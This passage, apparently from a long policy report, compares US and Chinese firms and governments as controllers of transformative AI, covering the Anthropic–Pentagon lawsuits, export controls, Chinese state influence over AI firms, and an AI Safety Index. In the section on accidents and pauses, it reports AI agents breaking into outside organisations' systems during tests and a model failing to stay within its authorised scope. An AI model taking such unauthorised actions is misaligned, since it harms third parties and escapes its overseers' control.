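Improvised rulings cause further uncertainty. In the LessWrong discussion of *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, someone who had played an AI Futures game wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt limited by how quickly the game master could make ad hoc decisions. An unusual plan for shared control might fail in a game because the game master had only a minute to decide how it would work.

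Games can also leave out the actors who would make a multinational plan work. Early versions of Intelligence Rising included other teams, but those without advanced AI research or direct power over it had little effect, so the designers focused on the two superpowers and their firms. Under that design, the Netherlands and Japan would have no team to threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, one of the main sources of leverage in Forethought's multinational proposal.

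Organisers could test some of these explanations by changing one feature at a time. They could make Chinese nationalisation pass the same checks as American nationalisation, or recruit people who have worked in Chinese firms and ministries to play the Chinese teams. If China still reached safe systems more often, the result would be harder to attribute to the rules or to Western players' assumptions.

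## How American firms and the US government have used their power

In 2026 Anthropic defied the Pentagon, and judges had to decide what the government could do about it. The dispute produced emails, contract drafts and sworn statements. These are better evidence of how a firm and a state behave when they disagree over control than simulation games, in which a facilitator decides whether a company can defy its government.

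### The contract and the two refused uses

Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Many come from Anthropic's sworn statements, which the government did not dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other American AI companies got agreements of the same size, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

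Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it had no technical way to switch off a model it had already delivered.

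In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

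The Pentagon's demand applied to other AI suppliers as well as Anthropic. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. This supports the government's claim that it was defending a general rule about suppliers.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers through which a foreign enemy might spy on or sabotage American systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Lin noticed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to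 national security and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As written, his order would have applied even to work unrelated to the military, such as a company that sold boots to the army using Claude to write its advertisements.

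The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws. Its written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, three days after the public announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But a deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon tests each replacement before approving it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery.

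This reflects badly on the Pentagon's competence. Its officials imposed an extreme penalty because of an error that, in Lin's view, Anthropic could have corrected if asked. They also didn't act as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, after approving the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

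### Why two courts disagreed

On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one against each designation. Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and one designation on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. In April the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges, who weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

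The final rulings came in August and September. They rest on two laws that sound alike but define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
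| Whether motive matters | Yes | No for the majority, yes for the dissenter |
| Judges | Lin | Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao; Karen Henderson dissented |
| Winner | Anthropic, 27 August | The government, 25 September |

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic won on four of its five claims. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she struck down the designation and the order to contractors to cut all ties with the company.

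The appeals court reached the opposite result. Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, and Katsas held that this training counts as "manipulating" the product because it changes how the product works (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

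Henderson replied that "manipulate" appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and should mean something equally hostile or deceptive. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reverses her view, apparently by omitting a "not".) According to National Law Review, the majority's reading could allow a software company to be treated as a supply-chain risk if it can cut off customers who don't pay.

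The difference between the statutes only partly explains the rulings, because the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract, since it had kept doing business with Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety. Each finding fits part of what the government did. Its general policy of requiring suppliers to allow all lawful uses explains why it stopped buying Claude, but not why it tried to stop boot makers from buying it too.

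Trump nominated both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, nominated Henderson, so party loyalty alone can't explain the vote.

### The position at the end of 2026

The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it, and contractors may use it for other business. In practice, it is unclear how far the ban extends. National Law Review gives the example of an accounting program that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract, and predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic altogether to be safe.

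On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Anthropic complained that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers "every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that former officials of both parties warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

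The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had apparently not announced a decision by early December.

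Neither side has softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of the interview, quotes him complaining that Anthropic forbids using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management. These limits are much broader than the two in the court record. According to Lin's order, Anthropic gave up nearly all its other limits during the negotiations.

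### Who should decide what the military does with AI

Underneath the lawsuits is a conflict between two good principles.

The first is that elected officials should set military policy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. It adds that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if the supplier means no harm.

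If a ship had to shoot down a hundred drones faster than sailors could approve each shot, a company's ban on autonomous weapons might lead to deaths. The company's managers wouldn't have to answer to the sailors' families or to voters. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, no commander could sensibly rely on that arrangement. An "all lawful uses" rule also protects people who share Anthropic's politics, because without it a chief executive with different politics could refuse to help defend an ally. Congress could still outlaw any use it considers wrong.

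The second principle is that a supplier may refuse work it considers unsafe or wrongful. A company that sells to the state doesn't become part of the state, and its engineers may know better than the customer when the product will fail. Refusal is most valuable where the law lags behind technology. Laws written when analysts had to read records one at a time may do little to limit a system that can read everyone's. Until legislators update them, a supplier that promises to allow all lawful uses is also allowing uses that legislators have never considered. Officials who dislike a supplier's terms can buy from another company, which is why Lin remarked in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

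The two principles are compatible while the government has other suppliers. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks. Anthropic could thus keep its own product out of uses it objected to, but it couldn't prevent those uses, because the military could get AI from other companies.

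If one firm had a decisive strategic advantage, the Pentagon could not replace it with another supplier. The firm's refusal would then be a veto over the armed forces, which is what Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. But if the state could override the firm, the public would lose the last supplier able to refuse. Someone who sided with Anthropic in 2026 because the Pentagon could buy from other firms should therefore be less sure about a similar dispute over transformative AI.

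The refusal is some evidence about Anthropic's aims, since the company knowingly risked punishment. The contract itself was worth at most $100 million a year, under 1% of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic reported in February. Losing every defence contractor as a customer would have hurt much more, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that cancellations might cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

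The refusal also brought in customers. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, and users reportedly deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. By May, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion. The next firm to refuse a government will know that refusing can be good for business, so its refusal will be weaker evidence of its principles.

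### Eighteen days of export controls

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting its models too much, but in June the Commerce Department intervened because of worries that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department barred foreigners from both models, which led Anthropic to switch them off. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 "in collaboration with" the government, according to Harris and Cho.

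The two interventions are consistent if the government wanted the final say over who may use a model and for what. They don't show that it had a settled view of how cautious AI companies should be.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic got its first court order after 27 days, which was quick for a lawsuit. A government that withdraws an order within three weeks may therefore never have to defend it before a judge. This is a serious gap in the checks on government if AI develops quickly, because 18 days could then matter a great deal.

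The episode is weaker evidence about the government's competence. The government hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether officials took a sensible precaution or made a mistake and quietly corrected it.

### Promises, accidents and pauses

In the same week that Anthropic refused to give up its limits on the Pentagon, it loosened its own safety policy without any request from the government. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, which took effect on 24 February, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

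The new policy removes the firm's promise to pause during a race, which is when the public most needs it. There is a case for the change, because if a careful firm stops while its rivals continue, the least careful firms may build the most powerful systems. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts behaviour like the firm's, since the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. This suggests that an observer should judge a firm's likely caution by its competitive position as well as its stated mission.

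Later in the year, the firms failed to control their own AI systems, which took actions that no employee had authorised. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

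The public learned about some of these incidents late. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July, although they dated back to April. The dates alone don't show whether the problem was competence (not noticing for months) or honesty (noticing and keeping quiet). In either case, the organisations whose systems were entered had less chance to protect themselves.

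The firms then slowed down. Their posts, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by the Associated Press and Reuters describe four steps.

| 2026 | What the firm did | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training | The July attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused riskier training for several weeks | The intrusions during its tests |
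| By 25 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, along with most uses in which they operate tools | More unauthorised actions by its agents |
| 28 September | News broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

No regulator is known to have ordered any of these steps, so they were legally voluntary, but the firms were under some pressure. By September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating the leading laboratories, and a senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Firms under such scrutiny have reasons to appear careful even if they are not.

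OpenAI's decision to shelve a nearly finished product is the best evidence of restraint here, because the firm gave up sales and acted after a test rather than after an attack on someone else. The evidence is still modest, because OpenAI itself decided what counted as a failure and when the problem was solved. It had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, and outsiders cannot independently judge whether the weeks in between were enough to fix the problem.

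Amodei proposed one remedy in September, when he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later pauses would be easier to judge if the evaluators could publish their findings, but the companies could also withdraw their access.

### The accord, the task force and talk of shares

The government's response was much gentler than its treatment of Anthropic in February. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

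An auditor could still find problems that managers have missed or hidden. Its usefulness depends on who chooses it, what it is allowed to see and whether it can publish its findings. A signatory that ignores its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps the anger of a president who has shown that he can hurt a company. That threat might work better than a small fine, but it would make compliance depend on the president's opinion of the company, which is worse than having a rule that applies equally to everyone.

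Anthropic signed the accord on safety controls four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. The White House accepted the company's promises about superintelligence while the Pentagon maintained that it could not trust the company with its supply chain. These positions do not necessarily conflict, because an accord on safety controls and a contract for weapons software raise different problems.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge could give the government better information about the AI laboratories. It could also move decisions about AI into agencies that work in secret, where the press and the public would be less able to check them.

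Another new body already has this problem. On 30 September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a group that advises the Pentagon on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company xAI supplies AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. They work under Michael, the official who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Three watchdog groups sued over the project's closed meetings and possible conflicts of interest, and on 23 November a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The nonprofit that runs the project for the Pentagon says taking part gives companies no advantage in winning contracts. The judge has not decided whether the project broke the law.

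Project Meridian makes it harder to choose between firms and governments, because the head of one of the firms being compared is helping to shape the US government's plans. People who prefer state control because they distrust technology executives might find the same executives advising the state.

The Trump administration has also discussed taking shares in AI companies or a portion of their profits. If the government owned part of OpenAI but not Anthropic, for example, excluding Anthropic would raise the value of its own investment. Equal stakes in all the leading firms would avoid this favouritism, but the government would still have a conflict of interest because it would own firms it regulates. Since the accord, the government has kept to lighter methods, such as testing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon before its release.

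### One administration and governments in general

Some of this conduct probably depended on who was in office. Another president might have ended the Pentagon contract with a routine letter and left other contractors alone. This administration itself accepted Anthropic's two limits for months, gave the company its $200 million agreement while they were in force, and approved Claude for sensitive work. The same government might not have started this dispute a year earlier, so the dispute can't support a prediction about how governments in general treat AI companies.

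The legal powers depend less on who is president. Congress passed the two supply-chain laws in 2010 and 2018, and later presidents can rely on the D.C. Circuit's interpretation of the second unless judges or Congress change it. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Henderson made much the same point. Even someone who trusts the next president therefore has reason to consider how later presidents could use these powers.

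The courts' record is mixed. Lin stopped the broadest orders within a month, and the agencies complied, with the government's purchasing office putting Claude back on its lists. But the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon, partly because the country was at war. If officials came to see the race for transformative AI as a permanent emergency, judges might defer more often, which would lower the chance that checks hold ($k$ in the scoring formula) at the time they matter most.

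The firms are a small sample too. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms, while several competitors accepted them, so neither response is typical of Western firms.

This evidence also doesn't come from any other Western government. Britain, Germany and Japan have different constitutions and no frontier AI company to come into conflict with. Their record might be better than the US government's only because they have had less power over AI to misuse.

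## How far Chinese firms are separate from the Chinese state

Anthropic publicly refused a Pentagon demand, sued the US government and won in one of two courts. A Chinese firm is a separate candidate for controlling transformative AI only if it could also refuse its government something important. The best evidence is how the Chinese state already directs AI firms and what those firms still decide for themselves.

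### Party branches and state shareholdings

The Chinese Communist Party has branches inside most private companies. Official figures put the number of branches at 1.6 million in 2023, according to an op-ed by Kai von Carnap of the University of Trier, and experts think nearly every technology company has one. The branches check that the firm follows regulations, teach employees the Party's ideology and watch for disloyalty. Some also help the firm get state money or influence its executives' decisions. Influence over executives matters most for control of AI, but the number of branches doesn't show how common that influence is.

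Few leaders of Chinese AI belong to the Communist Party. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, a company that traces Chinese shareholdings, found only seven Party members on a list of 52 prominent people. Most of the seven were officials or laboratory directors, and one was a chief executive.

The state also buys "golden shares", small holdings that carry special rights such as a veto. Sayari's *1% ownership stake. 100% veto power* claims that stakes of 1% let the state block strategic decisions and place Party personnel at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Sayari sells ownership data and wrote the brief to attract customers, so its use of the word "control" deserves some caution.

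The size of a state stake is a poor guide to its influence. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Chinese company to 18 government bodies, the largest holder being the national pension fund. All of them invested indirectly, through funds and partnerships, and many may only want a return. A national AI fund owns just 0.28% of DeepSeek, but on the reported terms of a June 2026 funding round, it is the only outside investor with a vote. The founder kept the other votes, so the fund can't outvote him unless it also has special rights.

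State investors can gain influence by supplying what a firm lacks. An expert quoted by China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, says they increasingly bring computing power and data as well as money. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* interprets the investment in DeepSeek as a way to coordinate its products with the rest of China's AI supply chain. DeepSeek's reported move to Huawei's chips fits that interpretation, though American export controls gave the firm a separate reason to move.

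### Intelligence law and content rules

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Critics read this as a duty to hand over whatever an agency wants. Defenders point to the quoted phrase and to Article 8, which requires agencies to respect people's rights. It is hard to tell who is right because a firm couldn't disclose that it had received or refused a request, so a lack of public cases is weak evidence that agencies rarely use the law.

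Registration is easier to observe. Since 2022, firms whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the authorities and assess their security, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a guide to Chinese AI regulation by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周. Later rules extended the filing duty to services that generate text, voices and images.

When Zhipu, the Beijing firm now also known as Z.ai, applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it told investors that it had to comply with at least half a dozen AI regulations and prevent the spread of information the government considers illegal. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) quotes its warning that a breach "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences". The warning shows how much power the regulators have. It also shows that Zhipu's interests differ from theirs,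 since a government department wouldn't list its own government as a business risk.

The newest rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties:

- Before launch, a provider must assess the service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator. It must do so again on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones.
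- It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, encourage self-harm or try to make users dependent.
- It must remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use.
- It may not generate content that undermines national unity or violates "socialist core values".

The article on prohibited content puts child protection and political censorship in the same list. The highest fine is about $30,000, a small sum for Alibaba, but regulators can also suspend a service and summon the head of the company.

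The July rules give the government a great deal of say over what a chatbot tells the public, but they exclude work assistants and scientific research. Latham & Watkins thinks they probably also exclude systems that a firm uses only internally. A firm could therefore build a very powerful system for its own use without reporting it under these rules.

### Limits on travel and foreign takeovers

The government has more direct power over the people who build AI. Leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials pick people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but restricting staff at private firms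 is unusual. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, who didn't know how many people the limits would affect. It reported in September that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

A regulation that took effect on 15 September lets the Chinese authorities ban citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so might harm national security or a criminal investigation, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) adds that the regulation sets no time limit for bans on these grounds. The immigration authority said that ordinary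 travellers have nothing to worry about, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). That may be true, but AI researchers are more likely than ordinary travellers to fall under the export rules.

These limits weaken one of the few checks researchers can apply themselves. An engineer who objects to a project can still resign, but threatening to resign is less effective if she can't join a foreign competitor.

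Moving abroad may not free a Chinese firm from state control. Manus, an AI start-up, began in China and relocated to Singapore, and Meta bought it in 2025 for $2 billion. In March 2026 Chinese officials called two of its founders to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about foreign-investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that China's main planning agency prohibited the takeover a month later in a one-line statement.

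Many governments, including the American one, block foreign takeovers of sensitive companies. The Manus case goes further because China acted after the sale and against a company based in another country, and it reportedly kept the company's founders from going home.

### Private founders, competition and the missing AGI project

The Chinese state founded none of the five leading AI start-ups that WireScreen studied. Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek from his hedge fund and holds 81.6% of its Chinese operating company, and Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of Moonshot's. The founder of MiniMax had 72.1% of the votes when it listed in January 2026, although he now owns less than a quarter of the shares. The DeepSeek and Moonshot figures cover only the operating companies in China, and some groups have also had a holding company abroad whose owners don't appear in Chinese records.

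Private money has long mattered to Chinese AI firms. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's AI equity funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, the year Beijing published a national AI plan. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) attributes this funding to Chinese and foreign venture capital as well as the state.

The firms also compete hard enough to lose a lot of money. Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) reports that Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 12 times its revenue of 191 million. Several start-ups have stopped building general models. A government running a single AI programme would be unlikely to pay for so much duplicated work. But the competitors aren't fully independent of one another. Tencent and Alibaba both sell their own models, and Tencent has also invested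 in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three.

Foreign customers give the firms another interest separate from the state's. Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), and would lose some of it if customers came to see them as arms of the state. The firms also face action from regulators. InternetUA cites a September report that the internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude. State bodies own shares in both firms. If the report is right, these holdings did not prevent the conduct or protect the firms from investigation.

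Open weights are more ambiguous evidence of a firm's independence from the state. When a firm publishes a model's weights, both the firm and its government give up control of the model. But Beijing promotes open models, partly because they win goodwill and users abroad, so publishing them isn't a sign of defiance. Publishing a model after officials had asked the firm not to would be much stronger evidence of independence.

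In April 2025 China passed a law to promote the private sector, promising businesses stronger legal rights. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that year that the law might signal a move away from state-led innovation, but that it was too early to tell. About a year later the government was restricting private researchers' travel and unwinding the sale of Manus. The law may still help ordinary businesses, but it evidently didn't stop the state from intervening where it thought strategic technology was at stake.

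Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also found no sign of major Chinese investment in a Manhattan Project-scale effort to build AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was near, and its leaders hadn't made AGI a national goal. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee much the same in April 2026, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. He said Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and government services, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI.

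This difference in aims is the strongest reason to treat firm and government as separate candidates today, but it may not last. Chan says that China is running something like a Manhattan Project for computer chips, so Beijing knows how to organise one when it considers a technology vital. Both assessments also predate the reported terms of DeepSeek's June funding round, which include a voting stake for the state.

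### Safety practice and the AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of firms' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its summer edition covers nine companies and uses evidence published up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including one who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded the companies in six areas:

- how they test for dangerous abilities
- the harm their models do now
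- their written plans for handling severe risks
- their preparation for AI that could escape human control
- their governance, including protection for whistleblowers
- how much they tell the public

The table shows each company's overall score out of 4.3 and its grades in three areas. The ninth company, France's Mistral, came last with 0.33.

| Firm | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance |
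|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B− | B |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 (C) | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 (C) | C | C | C− |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 (D+) | D− | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 (D−) | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 (D−) | C− | D− | D− |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 (F) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 (F) | D− | F | F |

The five American firms scored 1.78 on average and the three Chinese firms 0.74, a gap of about one grade. But the spread among the American firms was twice as large, and xAI scored below two of the Chinese firms.

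One objection is that the index rewards a Western style of disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that the grades rest largely on public documents and on a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer. American firms are used to publishing voluntary policies, while Chinese firms are more used to reporting to regulators. The Future of Life Institute gave the experts a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias, but admits that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company does little on safety or just doesn't disclose much.

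The grades allow a rough test of the objection. The governance grade depends heavily on published policies, while the "current harms" grade is meant to measure outcomes, mainly through safety tests of the models. When the letters are converted to numbers on the index's own scale, the American lead is about 1.4 points in governance but only 0.1 in current harms. Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but not enough to explain such a large difference. Disclosure therefore probably accounts for much of the overall gap.

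This doesn't show that the Chinese firms are equally safe. The harm tests cover problems such as bad advice and misuse, so they provide little evidence about whether a firm could control a much more capable system. All three Chinese firms failed the area that covers such control, as did Meta and xAI, and no firm scored above D+. Disclosure also has some value, because outsiders can't correct a safety plan they haven't seen.

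Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, which asked companies to publish plans for handling severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments that covered testing their models for serious threats. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, none of the three Chinese firms in its AI Safety Index had published a full safety framework, so Z.ai had still not fulfilled its 2024 commitment.

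The institute did find some good practice. Z.ai has procedures for responding to incidents and for reducing risks when it uses its models internally. Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a security team, and is more open than other Chinese firms in reporting its models' tendency to misbehave.

According to the index, the Chinese firms' ratings mostly reflect the rules they work under, and leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance is "complete passivity". If so, Chinese firms would be about as careful as the state made them, and an observer couldn't estimate a firm's $s$, its chance of keeping a system safe, without first judging the government's rules.

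### The government's record with AI

China has regulated AI early and repeatedly, with binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, on synthetic media and generative AI in 2023, and on ethical review in March 2026. The ethics rules require firms whose work could raise ethical risks to set up committees, and to seek expert review for some high-risk projects. The government's practice of checking services before launch would also be useful for more dangerous systems.

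Earlier Chinese rules dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data, and gave little guidance on AI agents that act by themselves, according to IAPP's *China's new AI rules*. Officials have therefore had much more practice at preventing forbidden speech than at judging whether a system might escape control. They have been working on a general AI law since mid-2023.

The government uses AI for censorship, propaganda and surveillance. Chinese models avoid politically sensitive subjects because the rules require it. In 2024 the internet regulator announced a language model trained on Xi Jinping's political thought, and an online propaganda campaign tied to the Ministry of Public Security began using AI-generated news presenters. SenseTime, Megvii and DeepGlint, three Chinese firms that make surveillance technology, are on American restriction lists because of that work. Together with the surveillance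 in Xinjiang described earlier, these uses of AI are direct evidence about $U$, the value of the outcome if nothing restrains the controller, because they show what the government would do with better tools for watching and persuading people.

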